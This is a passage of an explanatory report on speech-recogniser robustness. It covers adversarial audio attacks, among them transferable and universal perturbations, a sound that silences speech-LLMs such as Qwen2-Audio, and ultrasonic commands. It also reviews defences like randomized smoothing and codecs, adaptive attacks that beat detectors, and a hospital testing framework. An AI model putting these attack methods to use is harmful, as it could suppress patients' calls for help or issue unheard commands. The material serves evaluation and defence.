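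A run of failed attacks does not show that a recogniser is robust, because the next attacker may use a better method. The first perturbations against Lingvo had a success rate of zero in simulated rooms, but the same researchers then got past 60% by including the echo in their search for perturbations. An evaluator who stopped after the first result could have reported that echo protects the system.

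## Attack conditions and defences

Whisper's high error rates under attack come from tests in which the attacker knew the model's weights, altered the sound file directly and could spend minutes on each recording. Someone trying to fool a smart speaker from across a room usually has none of these advantages. An attack result therefore applies only to its threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Results for defences are limited in the same way, and many defences fail once the attacker knows about them.

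### What a threat model has to state

The conditions can differ completely between two products that use the same recogniser:

| Condition | A platform screens uploaded videos for hate speech | A smart speaker takes commands in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Full, if the platform uses an open model such as Whisper | Usually the responses only |
| Route | Changes to the file | Sound played in the room |
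| Preparation | A new perturbation for each video, with no hurry | One sound made in advance, or one made while somebody talks |
| Audibility | Viewers shouldn't notice anything odd | Depends on who is at home |
| Goal | Any transcript that hides the abuse | One particular command |

The platform is much easier to attack. Olivier and Raj give this example in their Whisper study, and also the reverse, where an attacker alters someone else's harmless recording so that the filter blocks it. In their tests, an untargeted attack on Whisper Medium took about two minutes of computing per recording and a targeted one about 25 minutes. Someone preparing an upload has time for either.

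The attacker's goal also determines how much an error matters. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who causes a patient's request for medical help to be transcribed as a statement that all is well.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack transfers if a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. As *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) explains, this reduces what an attacker needs to know, because the attacker can compute the perturbation on a model they can inspect and use it against one they can't. In image recognition, attacks often transfer even between very different models. If the same held for speech, keeping a model's weights secret would give little protection.

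Targeted attacks on speech recognisers mostly haven't transferred from one model to another. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites an experiment in which they failed even between copies of one model trained with different random seeds. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes more than 17,000 altered recordings that fooled one DeepSpeech model but none of nine others. In that paper's own experiments, which used a method meant to produce sturdier perturbations, five of ten commands transferred to other models at a moderate signal-to-noise ratio.

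Results against commercial services fall in between. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) reports an average transfer rate of 22% for one earlier method, which did better than two others, possibly because it altered the audio more. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) reports a higher rate for an attack that only has to cause a wrong transcript. Audio that fooled the model that was hardest to fool, a Google telephone recogniser, also fooled each of the others at least 42% of the time.

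The difference makes sense, since untargeted attacks are generally easier. These services have changed since the tests, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. And poor transfer doesn't protect a product built on an open model, because the attacker can download that model.

### One sound for every recording

A universal perturbation works on recordings the attacker has never heard. The attacker computes it once and can then reuse it, but it can't exploit the weak points of a particular recording. According to *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a paper on using perturbations to protect speakers from unwanted transcription, universal perturbations have to be large, which makes them noisy. Even so, a universal perturbation against Whisper's language detection worked at almost 40 dB.

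Universal attacks also work on language models that take speech as input. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, computed a short sound that silences a model when it comes before the speech. They tested it on LibriSpeech's test-other recordings with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. Both models ran with greedy search, which takes the likeliest next piece of text at each step, and with beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts in play:

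| Length of the added sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy search: no output, % | Granite-Speech, greedy search: no output, % | Granite-Speech, beam search: no output, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

Without the attack, Granite-Speech had a WER of 3.5% with greedy search and 3.3% with beam search. Beam search more than halved the attack's success with a 3.2-second sound, a benefit that couldn't be predicted from the small difference in WER. It didn't help Qwen2-Audio, which the same sound silenced 99.9% of the time.

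The attack is noticeable because the sound comes before the speech, so the speech can't mask it. Ma and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as someone who can't see inside the deployed system, but they needed the models' weights to compute the sound, and these results are for those same models. The table therefore applies to products that use those open models and provides little evidence about closed ones.

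Ma and colleagues also computed sounds that make a model perform a task other than the one it was given, and others that make it output nothing, but only for speakers of one gender or language. Such a selective attack could leave the average error rate looking tolerable while one group gets no transcripts.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes another universal attack on Qwen2-Audio, aimed only at the encoder, the part of the model that processes sound. The encoder comes from Whisper Large V3, so Qwen2-Audio may well inherit some of Whisper's weaknesses. Together with the earlier test in which noise from a laptop's loudspeaker disrupted Qwen2-Audio, these studies show that adding a large language model doesn't remove the problem. They date from 2025, so they could not have tested the commercial models of 2026.

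### Live speech, loudspeakers and ultrasound

An attack on live speech has to be ready before the speaker finishes. Xie and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can hear all of the speech, none of it (as in a universal attack) or only the beginning (as in their own attack). Their attack takes about 0.6 seconds to produce a three-second perturbation, which they consider fast enough for live speech.

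The tests did not fully reproduce the conditions of a real conversation. The attack beat PGD in every test that assumed no delay between hearing the speech and playing the perturbation, but computing the perturbation takes time, so a real attack would have some delay. The researchers also set the perturbation's strength relative to the loudness of the speech it would cover, which a live attacker would have to guess. They added the perturbation to the recordings mathematically instead of playing it in a room.

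Playing a perturbation through a loudspeaker adds echo and background noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone also distort it. The attack on Google's Lingvo worked in simulated rooms only when the perturbation was loud enough for listeners to notice. Olivier and Raj wrote in 2022 that their attacks on Whisper couldn't yet work over the air while people were speaking, though other researchers had managed over-the-air or real-time attacks on other recognisers.

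Inaudible commands are a different kind of attack. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, list the ultrasonic DolphinAttack of 2017 as the earliest attack on audio systems. It exploits microphones that turn certain ultrasonic signals into ordinary speech inside the device. The recogniser then correctly transcribes a command that nobody in the room heard. Since the recogniser's WER would already be 0%, making it more robust wouldn't help. Protection has to come from the microphone or from asking the user to confirm risky commands.

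### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to the input on purpose. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, the recogniser receives nearly the same mixture with or without the attack. For a system *f* that chooses one label from a fixed list, the smoothed system is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

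The defence makes many copies of the recording *x*, adds fresh noise *η* with standard deviation *σ* to every sample of each copy, and outputs the label *k* that the model assigns most often.

Voting is harder with whole sentences. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript won. They therefore used an older program, ROVER, which lines up the transcripts and votes on each word separately. These are their word error rates (%) on LibriSpeech's clean test set, without any attack, for DeepSpeech2, a recogniser from 2015:

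| Set-up | No added noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.7 | 27 | 63 |
| Vote among 16 copies | – | 20 | 50 |
| Model trained further with noise | – | 11 | 16 |
| Further training and vote among 16 | – | 9 | 12 |

Most of the errors that smoothing adds occur because the model can't handle the noise. With further training and voting, DeepSpeech2 did no worse at *σ* = 0.01 than it had without noise, although it had to transcribe each recording 16 times.

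The researchers tested the defence with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Random noise makes the gradient unreliable, so an ordinary attack may fail only because its search is poor. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over several noisy copies. Against their best defended model, getting even part of the target sentence into the transcript took perturbations ten times as large.

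In their later study, they briefly tried smoothing on Whisper Base:

| Whisper Base | Clean WER, % | Attack at 40 dB, WER % | Attack at 35 dB, WER % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

The system with *σ* = 0.02 makes nearly three times as many errors on clean speech as the undefended model, so a buyer choosing by clean score alone would reject it. Under attack at 35 dB, however, it makes fewer than half as many errors as the undefended model. Stronger noise gives worse results in every column, so more smoothing isn't always safer.

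Whether the defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. If a share *q* of the words comes from recordings attacked at 35 dB, smoothing with *σ* = 0.02 lowers the average WER only when

$$9.6(1-q) + 35.6q < 3.4(1-q) + 90.3q$$

which works out to *q* > 0.10. For a dictation program that nobody attacks, the buyer would be right to reject it. An average over words is a poor guide for a voice-controlled lock, though, because one successful attack can matter more than thousands of misspelt shopping lists.

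### What a certified bound covers

Smoothing is unusual among these defences because it can come with a proof. A certified bound guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the system's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The question has to have a small set of answers, such as whether the transcript contains the word "unlock". If the noisy copies give the same answer with probability *p* (above one half), that answer holds for every perturbation smaller than

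$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen and colleagues proved this result in 2019. For *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 2.33*σ*. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that *p* is at least 0.99 takes about 300 noisy copies that all agree.

The guarantee is weak for audio because a recording has so many samples. The total size of the added noise is about *σ*√*d* for *d* samples, so it exceeds the guaranteed radius by a factor of

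$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{2.33\,\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{160{,}000}}{2.33} \approx 172$$

for a ten-second recording, or about 45 dB. If a recogniser keeps giving the same answer in noise at 10 dB, the guarantee covers only perturbations at about 55 dB or quieter. Covering an attack at 35 dB would require consistent answers in noise at −10 dB, about three times the amplitude of the speech. Whisper Base has a WER of 77.9% in white noise at 0 dB, so it could hardly manage that. Its lower WER under attack at 35 dB is therefore a measurement against one attack, well outside anything that smoothing guarantees.

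A certified answer can also be wrong. If the recogniser transcribes almost every noisy copy of "lock" as "unlock", the proof guarantees that the output will stay "unlock" under small perturbations.

The bound applies to the total size of the change to the recording, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, found that smoothing a speaker-recognition system also worked well against attacks that cap the change to each sample, but the proof covers these attacks only when their total size is within the bound. The bound's meaning also depends on where the noise is added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that adding noise to the waveform and adding it to features computed from the waveform lead to different claims, even if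 the reported radius is the same. A sound placed before the speech or a heavy echo changes the recording by far more than any such radius.

### Training with noise

Smoothing works better on a model that has learned to cope with noise, and that training may help even without smoothing. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of recogniser on 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings. They trained each kind on the original recordings, then with changes of speed, then with changes of speed, background noise and echo. They ran a targeted attack on 300 recordings for each model. The table compares training on the original recordings with the full set of alterations:

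| Recogniser | Clean WER, % | WER in noise, % | Attack success, % | SNR of the attack, dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq 1 | 8.18 → 8.57 | 19.52 → 11.51 | 88.3 → 74.0 | 9.3 → 6.7 |
| Seq2seq 2 | 9.23 → 10.01 | 21.08 → 14.35 | 98.3 → 96.0 | 19.4 → 15.9 |
| Transformer | 9.90 → 8.51 | 19.91 → 18.85 | 100 → 100 | 28.9 → 27.6 |
| wav2vec | 3.11 → 2.95 | 5.39 → 5.12 | 100 → 100 | 18.5 → 18.3 |

(The SNR is again an average over short stretches of audio.)

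For the two seq2seq models, noise robustness and adversarial robustness improved together, while clean WER got slightly worse. The other two models, which relied more on pretrained components, gained little of either. With only one model per training method, the gains might partly reflect random variation between training runs. The wav2vec results also don't fit a simple explanation based on noise, because changing the speed alone forced the attacker to add over 4 dB more noise, but that benefit disappeared when the researchers also added background noise and echo.

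Pizzi and colleagues found no clear connection between a model's clean WER and how often the attack succeeded. The wav2vec model had by far the lowest clean WER, yet the attack succeeded against it every time.

These gains are small enough to be compatible with Whisper's vulnerability. Attacks on the seq2seq models needed perturbations about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. For Whisper, the gap between random noise and an attack that does similar harm is about 40 dB, a factor of 100. Training can make a model more robust to both noise and attacks while leaving most of that gap in place. The kind of attack may also matter. Whisper had almost no advantage over a comparable model against untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks, the kind Pizzi and colleagues used, needed stronger perturbations against its larger multilingual versions.

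A more direct approach is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to transcribe the attacked audio correctly. This takes a lot of computing and mainly protects against attacks like those used in training. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested several versions of it on Whisper Small. One waveform attack that remained fairly effective against some kinds of input processing was much weaker against the adversarially trained models. The paper's own attack changes features of the speech and then generates new audio from them, so training on altered waveforms may not protect against it.

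### Filters and codecs

Another defence cleans up the input and leaves the recogniser unchanged. Attackers often hide perturbations at high frequencies, where people hear less detail. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, therefore removed everything above about 7,000 Hz. On spoken digits, clean WER was 0.80% with the filter and 0.79% without it. WER measured against the attacker's chosen digits rose from 10% to 44%, meaning that fewer of them appeared in the transcript. Adding a second filter raised this to 94%, but also raised clean WER to 2.21%.

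The filter seemed to give protection with little downside, but only against an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did could keep the perturbation below 7,000 Hz. The researchers left such adaptive attacks, and vocabularies larger than the ten digits, to later work.

A 2026 study of codecs shows how much this omission can matter. Neural codecs compress speech by describing it with entries from a series of learned lists, each of which adds finer detail. With few lists, the codec damages the speech, and with many, it may preserve the perturbation. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* tested three such codecs, as well as the conventional formats MP3 and Opus, as defences for Whisper Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base. The researchers used 1,000 recordings from test-clean for the standard attack and 500 of those for the adaptive ones. These are Whisper's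 results, with the limit on how far the attacker could change each sample on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Defence | Standard attack, limit 0.001, WER % | Adaptive attack, limit 0.005, WER % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | – |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 7.0 |

Whisper's clean WER was 5.25% without a codec, so the neural codecs (the last three) seem to remove most of the harm. The results in the last column are suspicious because the attack does less damage there, even though the attacker knows the defence and may change each sample five times as much. The adaptive attack was probably searching badly.

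A tiny change to the audio usually leaves all the codec's choices of list entries the same, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the audio. The adaptive attack in the table got around this with a crude approximation, treating the codec as if it passed the sound through unchanged. The researchers then built another attack that approximates how the codec makes its choices. This attack raised WER substantially for codecs with few or a moderate number of lists, and removed most of the apparent advantage of a moderate number. They don't claim that this attack is the strongest possible either.

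Compression can also raise the error rate. Under the standard attack, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 10.1% without a defence and 17.5% with MP3 compression, probably because such heavy compression damages the speech more than the attack does.

### Changing number formats, and detection

A computer can run the same recogniser with numbers of different precision, and this rounding hardly affects ordinary speech. Targeted perturbations are so delicate that it often breaks them. Pizarro and colleagues used this in their 2026 study by choosing among three number formats (one of 32 bits and two of 16) at random for each recording. The results for the models trained in the 32-bit format are typical:

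| Recogniser | Clean WER, fixed → random format, % | Attack success, fixed format, % | Attack success, random format, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 2.04 → 2.04 | 100 | 61 |
| Seq2seq | 2.80 → 3.03 | 100 | 59 |
| Transformer | 2.15 → 2.15 | 100 | 69 |
| Whisper | 2.03 → 2.03 | 100 | 56 |

Each success rate comes from 100 recordings. The defence needs no retraining and barely reduces clean accuracy for most models, though one seq2seq model's clean WER rose from 2.92% to 3.84%. A clean test couldn't have shown the benefit, since three of the four models in the table have the same clean score with and without the defence.

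The protection is modest because the attacker's format comes up by chance a third of the time. Someone who can play the same sound five times has an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of getting that format at least once.

The same idea can be used to detect attacks by transcribing a recording in all three formats and flagging it if the transcripts differ too much. Pizarro and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their detector scored between 0.91 and 0.98 for the CTC and seq2seq models, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for the transformer and Whisper. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that uses the uncertainty in the recogniser's output, scored at least 0.94 throughout. Another detector, which compares the transcript of part of a recording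 with that of the whole, failed completely on recordings of one or two words, the length of many voice commands.

A detector doesn't recover what the speaker said, so the product has to ask the speaker to repeat it or refuse the request. This makes false alarms a real problem, especially where attacks are rare. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary recordings. Out of a million recordings, it flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary recordings, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine.

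Pizarro and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, using 100 German recordings and CTC models. When the attacker computed each perturbation to work in all three formats, every attack succeeded and the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.48, no better than guessing. These perturbations were only about 1 to 2 dB stronger than those computed without accounting for the defence. DistriBlock did somewhat better, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

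Combining the two detectors didn't stop the attacks either, but it made them much louder. In the most demanding combination, the average SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, so the added sound was nearly as strong as the speech or slightly stronger. This would be a useful defence when someone is there to hear the attack, but it wouldn't protect a smart speaker in an empty house.

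## Combining test results into a reliability claim

Suppose a hospital wants patients to be able to ask for water, different lighting or help with pain by speaking from their beds, and it has test results for two recognisers. To decide from those results whether either is reliable enough, it first has to write down who will speak, in what surroundings, and what happens when the transcript is wrong.

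### From a use to a list of tests

1. List the speakers, with their ages, accents and anything that affects their voices. Many patients are old, and some are hoarse or short of breath.
2. List the settings, such as a quiet room at night, a television, visitors talking, and a microphone two metres away. Include the hours when nobody is speaking to the system.
3. List the consequences of errors. A missed request for pain relief is worse than the wrong light.
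4. Find or record test speech for each condition that matters.
5. Set a limit for each condition before seeing any results.
6. State the threat model and attack the system under it.

The resulting claim might read, "For requests in English by adult patients within two metres of the microphone, with or without a television on, fewer than one request in 100 leads to the wrong action." It would not cover children or requests made in corridors.

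The logs of an existing product are a tempting source for the first two lists, but they undercount the people whom the product serves worst. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Most felt that they constantly had to adjust to get basic functions to work. They switched dialect or pronounced words with exaggerated care, and often blamed themselves for the failures, which no error rate records. Liang and Wassink also cite a finding that about 76% of people who find the effort excessive never go back to voice assistants. Those people are missing from the logs, and anyone who puts on a special voice for the machine looks like an easier speaker than they are. (The survey has a milder form of the same problem, because all its participants were regular users.)

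Test speech should also be new to the developer. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) checked 11 models from a public leaderboard for signs that they had adapted to VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. The researchers silenced names and numbers in the recordings to see whether models wrote the missing words anyway, and checked whether models reproduced known mistakes in the reference transcripts. Most models showed signs of adaptation on at least one of four tests, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

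Adding noise to a public test set may not stop a model from recognising the recordings. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes a way to check this by repeating the tests with silenced numbers and faulty references on noisy and echoing copies of the audio. In that paper, noise at 10 dB hardly changed overall WER, so if a model stopped copying faulty references under that noise, a general loss of accuracy would be unlikely to explain it. Until such checks are routine, it is safer to add noise to fresh recordings.

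### Limits that follow from consequences

Safety engineers have a method for the fifth step. Lohn describes how the car industry rates a possible failure by how badly it could hurt someone, how likely the situation is, and how easily people can keep control. These ratings determine the required level of assurance, from A up to D. For a life-threatening failure in a common situation, the level is D if people can hardly control the outcome and B if they can control it easily.

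A hospital would need its own scale, but the same reasoning applies. If the system repeats each request and waits for a yes, the patient can catch many mistakes, so the hospital can tolerate more recognition errors.

WER is an awkward unit for such limits because the hospital cares about whole requests. If each word has an independent chance *w* of being wrong, the share of *n*-word requests with at least one error is

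$$1 - (1-w)^n$$

If word errors were independent, 11% of six-word requests would contain at least one error at a word error rate (WER) of 2%, 43% at 9% and 74% at 20%. The true shares are lower because real errors cluster in difficult recordings. Many errors are harmless, so the hospital should also count the requests that lead to the wrong action.

Lohn cites a general industrial standard whose levels for systems in occasional use range from about one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses needs about 3,000 independent requests without a failure. The hospital would need that many in every condition for which it makes the claim.

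### Two invented systems

System A has the better clean score and system B does better on everything else. The hospital expects half of the words to come from quiet rooms, 30% from noisy ones and 20% from patients with accents that are uncommon in the training data:

| Condition | Share of words, % | System A, WER % | System B, WER % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Noisy | 30 | 20 | 9 |
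| Accented | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Weighted average | 100 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

A's average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 14 = 9.8. A hospital that chose by clean-speech score would buy A and get about 70% more errors than with B. If the ratio of noisy to accented speech stays at three to two, A has the lower average only when clean speech makes up more than 90% of the words.

The weighted average is a good way to choose between A and B, but a poor way to decide whether B is good enough. For that, the hospital needs a fuller report on each condition. Here is one for B in noise, again with invented results:

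| What to report | System B in noise |
|---|---|
| WER, with a 95% interval from resampling by speaker | 9% (7.2% to 10.8%) |
| Degradation from clean | 6 points |
| WER by group | 7% for patients under 70, 13% for older ones |
| Tail error | WER above 33% in the worst tenth of requests |
| Invented text | 4 words per hour of recording without speech |
| Severe errors | 11 wrong actions in 1,000 requests |

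Suppose the hospital had set a WER limit of 10% in noise. B's measured WER is below the limit, but the interval extends above it, so the hospital can't yet claim that B meets the limit. If the interval comes from 30 speakers whose individual error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the hospital would need about 100 speakers to bring the upper end down to 10%.

Patients over 70 are above the limit in any case. If they contribute a third of the noisy speech, they account for 10% of all the words. Lowering their WER from 13% to 10% would then reduce B's overall average by only 0.3 points, so a developer trying to improve that average has little reason to start with them unless each group must also meet its own limit.

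### Conditions that occur together

The example counts noise and accents separately, as if patients with unfamiliar accents spoke only in quiet rooms. For B, noise adds 6 percentage points to the clean WER and an accent adds 5. If the effects add up, the WER for an accented patient in a noisy room is 14%. If each effect instead multiplies the error rate, as it might when the listener's two sources of help fail together, the WER is 3% × 3 × 2.67, or 24%. For A, the same calculations give 32% and 140%. Testing noise and accents separately can't show which estimate is closer.

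Real systems can do much worse than addition would predict. In the WildASR experiments, short bursts of noise hardly affected the recognition of read English. Based on separate tests of noisy read speech and noise-free conversation, one would have expected a WER of about 22% for noisy conversation, but it was almost 88%.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five accents, four kinds of noise, three distances and three age groups make 180 combinations. It makes sense to begin with combinations that are common or in which a failure would be serious, such as an elderly patient calling for help while a television is on.

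### Why attacks have no weight

A hospital can estimate next year's share of noisy speech, such as speech over a television, from last year's. Past frequency is a less reliable guide to attacks, because attackers deliberately look for the recogniser's weaknesses. If nobody has attacked the system yet, attacks get zero weight in the average, so a recogniser that obeyed every attack would score the same as one that resisted them all. The frequency can also jump overnight if someone publishes a sound that works, especially against an open model that many hospitals use.

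A reliability report should therefore give attack results alongside the average error rate and state the threat model. For the bedside system, the attacker might know the model's weights, be able to play sound from a phone or a television programme but not alter files, and want to suppress calls for help. The report should also give the attack methods, the number of attempts, the success rate and the loudness of the added sound.

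The attack methods used in testing matter because a defence can work against some and fail against others. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares its new attack on Whisper Small with five established ones. The new attack kept error rates high for both adversarially trained models and systems that clean up the input. The existing defences were better suited to conventional attacks. A hospital can't test against future methods, so it should also plan for a successful attack by keeping the ordinary call button, which would limit the damage.

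### What current benchmarks cover

No public benchmark covers everything on the hospital's list. In this comparison of six, "mixed in" means that the condition occurs in the recordings but has no score of its own:

| Benchmark | Clean baseline | Noise | Distance or echo | Accents | Children or older people | Conversation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ASR Leaderboard | yes | mixed in | no | yes, in private sets | no | yes | no |
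| Speech Robust Bench | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| WildASR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| FFASR | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| GigaSpeechBench | no | mixed in | mixed in | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RW-Voice-EQ Bench | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Only Speech Robust Bench includes attacks, and these add computed changes directly to the audio file, so the results give little evidence about attacks played through a loudspeaker. None of the six has a category for people whose speech is affected by illness, which is a serious gap for a hospital. They also seem to lack a separate score for words that a system invents when nobody is speaking.

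RW-Voice-EQ Bench comes from Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI. Its recognition part has four private sets of English recordings, about 17 hours in all, on which Ayllon and colleagues tested 40 systems. These are the ranges for the ten leading systems:

| Speech | Lowest WER, % | Highest WER, % |
|---|---|---|
| Native accents | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Second-language varieties, such as Indian and Nigerian English | 6.6 | 13.0 |
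| Music in the background | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Noise in the background | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| Conversation | 6.5 | 8.8 |

A single score for "background sound" would hide the difference between music and noise. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, had a WER of 7.3% with music and 57.2% with noise. The benchmark also covers emotion, which the other five do not treat as a condition. All ten leading systems made more errors on excited or amused speech than on angry or frightened speech. ElevenLabs' Scribe, for example, had error rates of 7.8% and 4.2%, respectively.

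The accent set has 23 accents but only ten clips of each, less than three minutes of speech, so it can't support a limit for any one accent. The headline average gives about 40 minutes of background-sound recordings the same weight as 15 hours of conversation. Human annotators corrected transcripts that a model had drafted, which may favour systems whose transcripts resemble that model's. None of the four sets is clean read speech, so measuring degradation requires a clean-speech result from another test with different speakers.

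GigaSpeechBench adds another useful condition, specialist vocabulary. It contains English and Chinese recordings from 12 fields, with a list of important terms for each. Tu and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure service had error rates for those terms ranging from 7.8% in the humanities to 28.6% in artificial intelligence on English recordings, with 14.9% in medicine. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose systems are among the best in the benchmark, so an independent replication would be valuable.

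The Open ASR Leaderboard shows that even the length of a recording can change how systems rank. In October 2025, Srivastav and colleagues ranked an earlier version of Scribe twelfth on short English clips and first on long recordings. They left far-field speech to future work.

### What developers publish

The leaderboard's main measures are average WER and speed. Users can also sort systems by WER on a single dataset, which is more informative than the average.

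There is less evidence about what developers report themselves. Metzger and colleagues found few accent benchmarks in technical reports, but the latest system they counted is from November 2025, so their count can't show whether developers have changed their reporting since. Some developers do publish more than clean-speech error rates. The 2026 paper on the Greek-English recogniser includes results on meetings, and in 2022 OpenAI published Whisper's error rates at different noise levels.

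Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from people testing other companies' systems, often at firms with their own products, such as Hume AI, Boson AI and Treble Technologies. A developer could make outside checks much easier by releasing the transcript of every test recording with an anonymous speaker number. Anyone could then compute intervals, tail errors and, with the right labels, results by group.

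### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law already separates some of these claims. The EU AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whether a speech recogniser is high-risk depends on its purpose, or on whether it is a safety component of a regulated product, not on the fact that it recognises speech.

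The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The paragraph on robustness requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from contact with people. The paragraph on cybersecurity requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, output or performance, and it mentions adversarial examples.

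The robustness paragraph applies if a television causes a high-risk bedside system to mishear a patient, and the cybersecurity paragraph applies if someone has designed the sound to fool the system. A low WER on clean speech could be part of the accuracy declaration, but it couldn't show that the system meets the robustness and cybersecurity requirements.

Article 15 contains no numerical limits. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but providers still have to work out what "appropriate" means for their use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

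The requirements don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

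The amendment is also relevant to testing by group. In exceptional cases, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, provided that they follow strict safeguards and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. A developer can therefore legally use ethnicity labels to compare error rates, but only under these conditions.

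### The cost of broad testing

This testing takes a lot of work. Six conditions with 3,000 requests each require 18,000 recordings, or 50 hours of audio at ten seconds apiece, and someone has to find the speakers and check the outcomes. The results are also harder to compare, because another hospital with different patients and rooms would get different figures for the same recogniser, whereas anyone can run test-clean and get roughly comparable results.

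The clean-speech score is still useful for screening recognisers and for catching regressions, which are losses of accuracy from one version to the next. A recogniser with a WER of 15% on clean speech is unlikely to work well in a noisy ward, so a hospital can reject it before recording any patients. Repeating the test after an update takes little time, and if the WER on the same clean recordings rises from 3% to 5%, something has probably broken. An unchanged score doesn't rule out a regression, however, because accuracy may have fallen only for some accents or in noise.

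The hospital can also save money by running the cheap tests first and stopping when a system fails. Results from private recordings can still be partly comparable with public ones. Ayllon and colleagues scored their private recordings with the Open ASR Leaderboard's own scripts, so at least the scoring rules match. For screening, the hospital should set a cut-off and avoid ranking the systems that pass. With a 5% limit on the clean-speech error rate, A and B both go on to the noise test, where A gets one word in five wrong.
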